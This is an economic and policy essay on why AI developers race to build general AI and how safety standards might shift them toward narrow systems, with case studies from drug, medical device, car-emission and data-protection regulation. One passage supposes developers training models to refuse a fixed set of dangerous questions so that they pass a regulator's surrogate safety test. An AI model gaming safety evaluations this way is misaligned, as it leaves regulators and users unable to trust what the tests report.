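These passages show that Anthropic is automating its research and expects to go further. Anthropic doesn't say in them that it will fail commercially unless it removes people from the process, and the quoted remark about keeping up with rivals is about frequent releases. The amended filing, published after Zvi wrote, also fits his reading less well. In it, Inc. Russia reports, Anthropic promised to keep people involved in AI development even if full automation became technically possible. Anthropic added that its progress might soon accelerate sharply, though it had not judged any existing model to have crossed its threshold for this. "Closing the loop" fairly describes the direction of the work, but the claim that Anthropic's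 survival depends on it rests on Zvi's account.

Safety work uses the same chips, money and researchers as this effort. In its draft filing, Anthropic called safety "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, but did not say how much it spends. It had separately disclosed that safety took about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research in a sample week in July. That is higher than Tegmark's guess of 1 per cent for the industry, but his guess was about whole budgets, and Anthropic's figure covers only one week, which it chose itself. For investors, this means more safety research may slow progress on the models that bring in revenue.

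### Specialists that rent and specialists that build

Many companies that sell AI for a single job rent a general model and build a product around it instead of training their own. In 2025 Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue came from selling this kind of access, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Renting lets a specialized company start quickly without paying for research, but it then depends on a supplier that may decide to sell the same product.

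Cursor, a code editor, became popular by letting programmers use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others within the editor. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it became a direct competitor to Cursor while still supplying it with an essential component. Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025, which made it less dependent on other companies' models. Suppliers can also refuse to sell. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, another coding assistant, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company.

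By the third quarter of 2026, over half of the Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year used at least one of its applications as well as its platform for building their own, up from around 30 per cent at the end of 2025. Five customers supplied 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Losing one of them would hurt the company, so large buyers still have some bargaining power.

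Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet founded in 2021 to design drugs with AI, has taken the other route. It developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind. No supplier of general models can take its main technology away. In January 2024 the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it $82.5 million upfront, and up to about $2.9 billion more if the research met its targets. It raised $600 million from outside investors in 2025, a large sum for a young drug company but less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic raised when it listed.

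The difference in money partly reflects how the two companies get paid. Anthropic can charge for a model on the day it releases it, while most of Isomorphic's possible income depends on drug research that takes years. Isomorphic's drugs also need a regulator's approval, unlike Claude. An approval rule for general models would narrow that gap. A specialist company that rents a general model would lose its product if that model failed to win approval, while one with its own narrow system could carry on and might gain the other's customers. Specialists would then have more reason to pay for training their own narrow systems.

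### If competition drives prices down

If rivals catch up quickly, the winner of the race may not be able to charge the high price that the commercial case for racing assumes. Suppose a frontier model saves a customer $100 on some task, and an older or freely available model saves $90 and costs $5 to run. The customer gains $85 from the cheaper model, so the frontier developer can charge no more than $15, and the customer keeps at least $85 either way. If serving the task costs the developer $10, it keeps at most $5 to pay for its research.

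Likewise, if only one company had superintelligence for years, it could charge a large part of what the system was worth. If three companies had it within a few months of each other, or someone published the weights so that anyone with enough chips could run it, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it. In the two-firm game, cutting the prize for racing alone from 40 to 15 allowed both firms to stick to tools. Price competition could reduce the real prize similarly, but only if developers expected it before they invested.

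So far, competition hasn't taken away Anthropic's gains. In the first half of 2026, it kept 85 per cent of its revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 per cent a year earlier. It has cut prices but says it preserved its margins. According to the company, a task costs about 40 per cent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, partly because of better efficiency.

A shortage of computing probably helps, because suppliers have little reason to undercut one another when customers want more than they can all provide. The shortage could end as new data centres open, and Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. The 85 per cent comes from half a year of exceptional growth, so it is weak evidence of what customers would pay in a mature market.

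Falling prices might lead a developer with fixed costs to build new models faster, since only the newest model can sell for a high price, even briefly. The developer could also use its models in its own research, where a better model is useful whatever customers will pay for it. But investors would have less reason to fund this work. WGCU reports that investors were already worried about returns on AI spending, and that the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, had fallen more than 11 per cent from early October to Anthropic's first day of trading.

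Many customers also care about qualities other than top capability. A bank that processes a million documents may prefer a cheap model that rarely makes mistakes to a brilliant one that sometimes ignores instructions. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because customers suffer much of the harm when an AI agent deletes their files. Demand for control gives developers a reason to make general models more reliable, but it doesn't require them to build narrow ones.

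### What today's revenue rewards

Anthropic's customers pay for general models that write code and do office work, and they pay more when those models improve or can work for longer without help. Current revenue is good evidence that customers will pay for breadth and autonomy. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would pay for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at everything, because nobody is buying that yet.

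Investors are paying for more than current revenue. At $83 a share, and counting all the shares it may have to issue, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The draft filing described to investors a "Powerful AI" that would exceed top human experts in nearly all cognitive fields and work for weeks with little human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*. This is close to what many people mean by superintelligence. But a share price combines many expectations, and a buyer who expects only a much better coding assistant in every office could also think $83 is a fair price.

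Anthropic may not need superintelligence to cover its costs, either. If AI suppliers earned $400 billion a year by doing a tenth of the world's knowledge work cheaply, a quarter of that would roughly cover Anthropic's average annual computing commitments to 2030, though it would need more for its other costs. AI that did routine office work reliably could in principle bring in that much without outperforming the best scientists or designing its own successor.

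Getting developers to stop there is difficult because each improvement on the way to superintelligence pays for itself. A model that can work alone for a day earns more than one that can work for an hour, and one that can work for a week earns more still. Each improvement also speeds up the developer's research. A company never has to decide to build superintelligence and ask customers to finance it, because its existing customers already make the next model worth building.

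The Future of Life Institute's tiers would interrupt this sequence well before superintelligence, because they would probably hold back the coding agents that bring in much of Anthropic's revenue today. In the two-firm game, tool makers could fall back on a business worth 10. A company that earns its money from general agents and owes $105 billion a year for computing has no such business ready, so it would have strong reason to fight the standard before redesigning its products.

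## Motives other than profit

Anthropic's accounts help explain why a company that already sells a general model keeps improving it, but not why anyone set out to build one before there were customers. OpenAI chose its goal years before it earned any money, so its founders had a motive other than current sales.

### A goal before a product

In 2019 an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would generate revenue, and he said "we have no idea". The company had promised its investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman told them he meant it. Brian Merchant's *AI Generated Business* (2024), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opens with this exchange and follows how OpenAI described its purpose over the years.

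OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015. In its announcement, it discussed "human-level AI" and said it aimed to benefit humanity without having to produce a financial return. The term AGI became central in its April 2018 charter, two months before it released its first GPT model and more than four years before ChatGPT. DeepMind's founders also set out to build general AI in 2010, four years before Google bought their company for about $500 million.

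Merchant doubts that OpenAI's founders were as selfless as their announcement suggested. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly wouldn't stop developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk had already tried to talk DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis out of selling to Google. Merchant concludes that OpenAI was probably a hedge against Google's dominance. The emails show rivalry with Google, but they are weaker evidence of a plan to make money. Three months before that email, when he had no AI company to promote, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

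By Altman's account, OpenAI's leaders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would require billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a non-profit. They created a for-profit company in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July. OpenAI said at the time that selling a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology instead.

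Merchant finds that OpenAI tended to talk about AGI when it was raising money or needed to remind people of its mission. For instance, it published the charter soon after announcing Musk's departure and put AGI in the headline of the Microsoft announcement. He notes, however, that OpenAI didn't mention AGI when it announced Microsoft's investment of another $10 billion in January 2023. The timing shows that the goal became useful for fundraising, but not how firmly anyone believed in it, since a company that sincerely wanted to build AGI would also talk about it to investors.

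The strength of that belief affects whether a safety standard can stop a firm from racing. In the approval game with a pass probability of 0.2, a firm that races alone nets 3.8, while a firm that makes tools gets 10 if its rival also makes tools. A firm that wants only money therefore makes tools. A firm that also values having built superintelligence, whether or not it can sell the result, races anyway if it values that achievement at more than 6.2. If the extra value comes only from getting superintelligence to the public, it counts only when the system passes, so it would have to exceed 31 to change the decision.

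A rule on sales would thus affect founders who mainly want to build superintelligence less than founders who want to get rich from it. It would still limit what the first group could spend. Developers need money for chips, as OpenAI's leaders learned in 2017, and most of the people who provide it expect a return.

### What developers say they are building now

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would serve its own laboratory more than any customer. In June 2026 the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI is pursuing this because it could speed up scientific discovery, and that the company also promises a personal AI for everyone on Earth. Anthropic discussed the same prospect more cautiously and warned of a loss of control.

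Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in June 2024, announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. By March 2025 the company was worth $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the AI Now Institute cites. A company with nothing on sale has no revenue to lose under an approval rule, though it still depends on its investors' patience.

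Several AI leaders have criticized the term AGI. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* quotes Altman calling it "not a super useful term", Amodei saying he has always disliked it, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, calling it outdated. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone would soon achieve AGI as defined in his company's contract with OpenAI. According to leaked documents, the two companies had defined this scientific goal in financial terms, as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

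Gizmodo suspects that the leaders were backing away because language models can't reach AGI. That explanation doesn't fit well with OpenAI's subsequent talk of automated research, which is more specific than AGI and hardly less ambitious. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) again described an OpenAI release, GPT-6 Astra, in terms of progress toward AGI.

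### What employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI's abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. They add that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

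The signatories include Amodei, Sutskever, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Dean Ball, who had argued against Tegmark's ban and has since joined OpenAI, signed too. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, writing that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

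These people run or work on the projects that worry them, and they describe their position as much like the two-firm game. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, also calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. Altman's 2015 email to Musk rests on the same belief. The belief makes racing easier for a developer to justify, because abstaining seems to change only who gets there first.

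Because employees chose whether to sign, the list of signatories can't show how common these views are. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from 28 July, when 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages rely on LinkedIn for the size of each workforce. Employees who hadn't signed may have disagreed, never seen the statement, or worried about their careers. Of the 1,134 signatories in a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the same day, 267 were anonymous.

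The signatures are also weak evidence of dissent within the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and it is easy to sign something your employer supports. According to a reporter's notes in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman said that OpenAI took part in the statement's "language". The wording was also vague enough to suit people with very different fears. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, welcomed the statement but wanted it to mention the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with him but thought that many people would not have signed if it had included the word "stop".

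The signatories want a way to control how fast general AI develops, but they don't ask their employers to build narrow systems instead. The statement is therefore better evidence that insiders want help managing the race than that they want to switch to other products.

### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to the same problem is a "race to the top", in which a developer shows it can be careful and still succeed, recruits and customers reward it, and rivals have to become more careful to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

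Amodei gave his evidence for the strategy in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said Anthropic had funded research into how models work internally for about four years before the work had any commercial value, and had published the results for others to use. It had also held back its first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, partly because it didn't want to start a race. After Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, he said, the other companies all followed within a few months.

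The research and the delay show that Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices, but the delay didn't prevent a race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Only the scaling policy is evidence that rivals copied Anthropic. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months to publish its own version. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before Meta published, it and 15 other companies had promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Official pressure may explain Meta's decision better than Anthropic's example does.

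The same article distinguishes pressure to be safer from an assurance that nobody acts unsafely. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, and a company that fixes the problem forces its rivals to fix it too. But if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, it isn't enough for most developers to improve. Mowshowitz accepts part of Amodei's premise, since he thinks more safety work would increase a developer's sales. But he thinks all the labs are "massively underinvesting" in it. If he is right, developers are neglecting even safety work that would pay for itself, and competition is unlikely to produce safety work that would lose money.

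Anthropic has become less willing to act alone. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that the company had pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. According to Daily Sabah, the company revised its guidelines in February 2026 to separate what it will refuse to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid. In his September essay, Amodei still hopes for a race to the top, but two of the three steps he proposes depend on coordination between companies or governments.

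Even if the strategy works, it gives a developer a reason to stay in general AI, because Anthropic can influence its rivals only while it competes with them at the frontier. Amodei also told TIME that finding out what the dangers are requires building and studying powerful systems. A company that turned to narrow tools would no longer have those systems to study. A developer with these motives might still welcome a binding standard for general models, because less careful rivals would have to meet it too. Amodei has asked governments to require other frontier developers to accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic has voluntarily agreed to do.

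### Rivalry between countries

Some people expect the first country with superintelligence to gain lasting power. If AI can improve AI, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up, and the leading country could use its advantage to dominate others militarily and economically. On this view, a country that slows down for safety risks becoming permanently subordinate to another.

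Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China partly for national security reasons. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls to about a quarter each year. Companies respond by spending about ten times as much, because smarter models are worth more. At those rates, a developer gets 40 times as much from its training budget each year, while a rival that can't increase its spending gets only four times as much. Amodei therefore took the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap but strong models as a reason to restrict chips more firmly. The restrictions also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so we can't tell from his support for them whether he cares more about national security or market share.

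The AI Now Institute calls the US government the race's "chief enabler" under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In January 2025, Trump signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which Ronald Reagan's government spent about a billion dollars on general advances in AI. Officials wanted new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field, but they also hoped for commercial uses. The programme failed, but it shows that governments will pay for general AI long before customers do. A government that believed a decisive lead was possible could fund such work again by buying a system that an approval rule kept off the market.

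Katja Grace, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), questions whether winning the AI race is worth anything. Competitors can race towards something that harms whoever gets it, so the fact that companies and countries are racing doesn't prove that speed serves even their selfish interests. Tegmark's prediction that China's leaders will stay out of the race rests on similar reasoning. Both arguments depend on superintelligence being hard to control, and an official who thinks engineers will manage to control it still sees an enormous prize in winning.

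A developer can also argue for speed without believing in lasting dominance. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Every developer can say this about the others, and American companies can say it together about Chinese ones. Anthropic proposed that all frontier developers suspend their work together, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Few people expect anyone to meet that condition soon, according to Daily Sabah.

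The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about dangerously powerful AI can encourage the arms race with China, because they give governments a reason to keep the technology from China. Many of the people who give these warnings want to stop that race.

### Warnings as marketing

Some critics think developers exaggerate their fears. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, told Daily Sabah that the labs' talk of slowing down sounded like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash before they sold shares. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would disadvantage its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

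Merchant explains how a warning about AI can help sell it. An AI that might be powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds powerful enough to replace expensive staff, and a company that worries about the danger seems the safest place to buy it. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Musk wrote to the other founders that there was great value in "having the public root for us to succeed". But Merchant accepts that many of these people believe what they say. A true and sincere warning could attract customers too, so nobody can judge a speaker's honesty by whether the warning helps sales.

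The sacrifices people make by issuing warnings are more informative about their motives. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the call, and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. A chief executive who only wanted a higher share price would probably have said something else. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, sees a larger sacrifice in November 2023, when OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of chief executive and he declined. But Amodei already ran a fast-growing company he had co-founded, so he gave up less than Dubach suggests.

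The rules a developer supports are also evidence of its motives. If Sacks is right, Anthropic should favour heavy requirements that only a large company can afford. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of nearly the opposite, lobbying to weaken proposed rules in California, New York and the European Union while claiming to support strong oversight. If the accusation is accurate, it counts against both Sacks's theory and Anthropic's stated support for regulation. The best evidence of sincerity would be a developer backing a specific rule that delayed its own next model more than its rivals'.

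Warnings from people who leave AI companies are harder to dismiss as advertising. Jacob Coxon signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee. By September he had left and was warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He may be wrong about the danger, but he had no product to sell. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, echoed his warning while still working there.

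If the sceptics are right that companies talk about superintelligence only to impress investors, safety standards should more easily change what those companies build. They would lose little by dropping the subject and selling whatever a regulator approved. It would be much harder to redirect developers who believe that someone worse will build superintelligence if they don't. A rule that covered only sales would leave them free to keep trying for as long as they could pay for the work.

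## What safety rules did to product choice in other industries

Firms in other industries have worked under binding safety rules for decades. Some responded by developing different products, while others developed fewer or added a safety device to a product they already made. Tegmark and Aguirre's prediction depends on developers switching products, so a study that only counts new products is weak evidence for or against it.

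### New drugs after 1962

Since the 1930s, American drug companies have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs are safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required them to prove that each drug works. The economist Sam Peltzman found that companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active chemical from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

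Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the drug market before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the new law. The model predicted 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, so the law appeared to explain the whole fall. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) concluded that patients lost much more from effective drugs that never reached the market than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

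The mix of products changed much less than the number. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing ingredients, also fell, from 298 a year to 94, so drugs with a new chemical rose only from 12 to 15 per cent of all new drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that Peltzman also found no fall in the incidence of ineffective drugs, which Congress had passed the law to keep off the market. If he was right, the law mainly reduced the number of new drugs in general, rather than ineffective ones in particular.

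The main dispute is over what caused the fall. The FDA and others argued that scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Critics of the law replied that the number of new drugs had fallen much faster in the United States than in the rest of the world, even though other countries were also tightening their rules. That comparison supports Peltzman's case, but thalidomide may have made American companies and doctors more cautious even without the law, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of that caution from the effect of the law.

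An approval rule for AI could likewise reduce the number of new systems without moving money from general models to narrow ones, if both were about equally likely to pass the test. In the two-firm game, a rule that covered both tools and superintelligence turned firms toward tools only when tools were more than 3.4 times as likely to pass.

### How trial length steers cancer research

Cancer research provides better evidence that a burden of proof can change what companies develop. To sell a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. The company can show this quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year, but not if most would survive for a decade.

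*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One followed men with advanced disease for about a year and took three years in total. The other followed men with early disease for about nine years and took 18. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one. A patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for it before trials begin. Without an extension, three years of trials would leave a drug with at most 17 years of protection, and 18 years of trials would leave it with at most two.

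The three economists then looked for the same pattern across all cancers, using a registry of trials from 1973 to 2011.

| Patients in the trial | Share who survive five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has come back after treatment | Very low | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer is still in one place | About 70% | 6,083 |
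| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | About 500 |

Across 201 groups of patients, defined by type and stage of cancer, each additional 10 percentage points of five-year survival was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life lost to each cancer, made little difference.

Companies might avoid early cancers for other reasons, such as a lack of promising ideas. To check this, Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers, where doctors can tell from blood counts and bone marrow whether a drug has worked. The FDA accepts these measures as surrogate endpoints, which stand in for survival and are quicker to measure. In a sample of approved drugs, 92 per cent of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53 per cent of the others. Blood cancers with longer patient survival did not have fewer trials. Those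 with very poor survival, for which trials are short anyway, had about as much research as other equally deadly cancers, which makes it unlikely that blood cancers are just easier to study.

From this comparison, the economists estimate that each extra year before a drug can go on sale reduces research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. Delay also reduces publicly funded research, but by less. When survival is 10 percentage points higher, there are about 9 per cent fewer public trials and 13 per cent fewer private ones. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

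Two articles question the pattern. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* argues that the registry is a biased sample of all cancer trials. That would matter if the registry missed companies' trials of early cancers more often than their other trials. But Budish and colleagues also found the pattern in FDA approvals, which don't depend on the registry, though they had usable records for only 39 drugs. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* objects that companies mostly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and that patients with three of these often live a long time. But these cancers are very common, so companies may choose them for the size of the market, which Budish and colleagues' estimates take into account.

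Under an approval rule for AI, money should similarly move toward systems that developers can test quickly. A developer can check the findings of a program that detects tumours in scans against biopsy results within months. Nobody knows what trial would show that an autonomous agent will stay under human control, or how long it would take. Of the studies from other industries, this one best supports Tegmark's prediction.

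Cancer research also shows that the easiest product to test may not be the one people need most. Companies neglected prevention, even though it could save many lives. An AI safety rule might similarly steer developers away from a narrow tutoring program whose effects on children take years to appear, and toward a general assistant that passes a week of safety tests.

A safety standard's effect on what AI developers build would depend heavily on which surrogate endpoints the regulator accepted. *Cancer medicines* criticises companies for favouring whatever measures bring a drug to market fastest, "whether valid or not". *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* says that surrogates have probably changed which patients companies test new drugs on, because companies can now start with a larger market. If an AI regulator accepted a standard set of dangerous questions as its surrogate for safety, developers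 could keep building general models and train them to refuse those questions.

The effect may not be the same size in AI. A drug company permanently loses part of its patent term when a trial takes longer. AI developers depend much less on patents and more on being a few months ahead of their rivals. If an approval rule delayed every developer by a year, the leader could still be a few months ahead afterward. The delay would hurt the leader much more if rivals abroad, or rivals with products that are easier to test, did not have to wait.

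### The wait for the first device

Tegmark expects AI companies to compete to be first through approval, as drug companies do. Evidence from medical devices, such as pacemakers and artificial joints, makes this less certain. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 34 per cent longer than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. Earlier research on drugs had found that the second company waited longer than the first, but only by about a week.

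Stern's thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), which covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, estimates that this delay could cost the pioneer about 8 per cent of a device's lifetime revenue. Stern tested whether the delay arose because officials needed time to understand a new technology, and found that how new the technology was made little difference once the new category was taken into account. The test used devices that the FDA had put in a new category only because of a design change. One was an implanted defibrillator that corrected dangerous heart rhythms using two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The FDA already understood defibrillators, but the first company in the new category still had to wait longer.

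The delay seems to come mostly from uncertainty about what an application should contain. Once the FDA published objective criteria for a type of device, later applicants won approval faster. The first applicant therefore pays to work out what evidence will satisfy the regulator, and its rivals benefit. Companies short of money were less likely to go first.

AI resembles devices more than drugs here, because AI products differ widely and no regulator has settled what a safety case for a general model should contain. The first developer to submit one might spend a year negotiating over the tests, and its rivals could then copy the format. This would reduce the reward for being first, which makes restraint easier in the two-firm game. But it would also discourage a small company from seeking the first approval for a new kind of narrow tool. A regulator that wanted more of these tools could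 publish the criteria for them early.

Rules for imitators also affect how much a company gains from being first. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that when US regulators made it easier to sell generic drugs, consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost through weaker incentives to invent new drugs. An AI regulator that demanded full tests from every imitator would shield the first developer to pass from competition. If the first system to pass was a general model, its developer would have more money to build the next one.

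Researchers also disagree about whether strict approval does more good than harm. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* studied types of device that the FDA had moved into a less strict class. Companies then produced more and better new technologies, smaller and less experienced firms gained the most, and severe injuries did not increase. When a type of device left the strictest class, about ten times as many companies with no previously approved device entered the market. However, the FDA chose which types to move, and it presumably chose ones it already understood well. The result supports relaxing rules as evidence builds up, but it doesn't show that strict approval was unnecessary at the start.

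Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American medical device rules with Europe's less demanding ones. They concluded that the American rules were close to optimal and that Europe would gain from more testing, because trials give doctors information they would otherwise lack. Buyers of AI agents have a similar problem because they can't easily tell a reliable agent from one that usually works. An approval process could therefore increase sales of the systems that passed, including general ones.

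### When suppliers fear lawsuits

Some critics of approval rules would rather rely on lawsuits after harm occurs, and Aguirre would use strict liability alongside approval. Medical implants show how the threat of lawsuits can affect companies that had little to do with designing a product. In the early 1990s, after the small company that made a line of jaw implants went bankrupt, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. In response, DuPont and other large plastics suppliers refused to sell to makers of permanent implants.

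*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares how innovation changed in implants and in an unaffected comparison group after this rise in legal risk. Implant innovation fell sharply. The suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not fall significantly, presumably because implants used only a tiny fraction of what they sold.

A company that sells a general AI model is in a similar position to those suppliers. If hospitals accounted for 1 per cent of its revenue but half of its expected lawsuits, it could stop serving hospitals and keep improving the model for everyone else. Specialist companies that build medical tools on the model would then lose their product. Liability would then reduce the number of specialised tools and barely affect work on general models, the reverse of what Aguirre intends. His plan to shield makers of more limited systems from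 strict liability would help only if it also covered their suppliers.

Lawsuits can also change the direction of product development. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. After a lawsuit, the sued company and its competitors introduced fewer new devices of the type involved, but the study found no decline in new devices of other types or in the companies' patenting. It also found signs that litigation leads companies to develop safer devices. This suggests that AI developers would respond to lawsuits over a particular use by making that use safer or dropping it. But device companies learned from injuries to individual patients, and AI developers can't rely on lawsuits to learn how to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

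### The car that kept its engine

Drug and device regulators judge each product on the evidence for it, but Congress set carmakers emission limits that no car on sale could meet. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required them to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by a similar amount by the 1976 model year. Economists call such a rule technology-forcing because firms have to invent or perfect a technology to comply.

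The carmakers said they couldn't meet the limits in time. In 1973 the government gave them another year but set interim limits. Most new American cars in the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Oil companies also had to sell unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst. Congress later postponed the full limits again, into the 1980s for some pollutants. The law forced companies to adopt a new technology, but several years later than Congress had planned.

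Carmakers could meet the US exhaust limits of the 1970s while still building the same kind of car. They could also have switched to electric motors or new types of engine, and Honda did design an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. The big American companies mostly kept their engines and cleaned up the exhaust, which let them go on using their factories and selling the cars customers already wanted. AI developers have the same reason to add filters and monitoring to general models instead of replacing them.

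The method also depended on things that AI lacks. An inspector could measure grams of pollutant per mile on a standard test, and chemists had been working on exhaust catalysts since the 1950s, so Congress was demanding that companies perfect a known approach. Researchers have no working prototype of a way to control superintelligence. A law that required proof of control could still draw money into finding one, but it might also act as a ban on superintelligence for a long time.

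Supporters of the Porter hypothesis often cite the catalytic converter. In 1995 the business scholar Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that pay for some or even all of the cost of compliance. Critics asked why companies would need a law to make them do something profitable. Later research supports fairly well the modest claim that environmental rules lead to more environmental innovation, but the evidence that companies end up better off is mixed. By analogy, AI safety standards would probably lead to more safety research, which is valuable in itself, but the hypothesis doesn't predict that developers would move to narrower products.

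### Rules that cost the same for everyone

The cost of complying with a general rule can change which firms stay in a market, even if no regulator examines their products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after the European Union's data-protection law took effect in 2018. They estimate that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps then fell by half.

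Counting apps overstates the loss if many of them had hardly any users. The economists' model of the market is meant to account for this, and it still estimates that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps. It leaves out the benefits of better privacy, so it can't show whether the law was worthwhile. The study also measures the number of apps lost more directly than it measures changes in what developers chose to build. Most app developers are tiny compared with a frontier AI developer. A fixed cost of a few million dollars would barely affect Anthropic, but it could put a ten-person company that makes one narrow system out of business. A rule could therefore increase general models' share of the market unless it imposed lighter duties on small developers or narrow systems.

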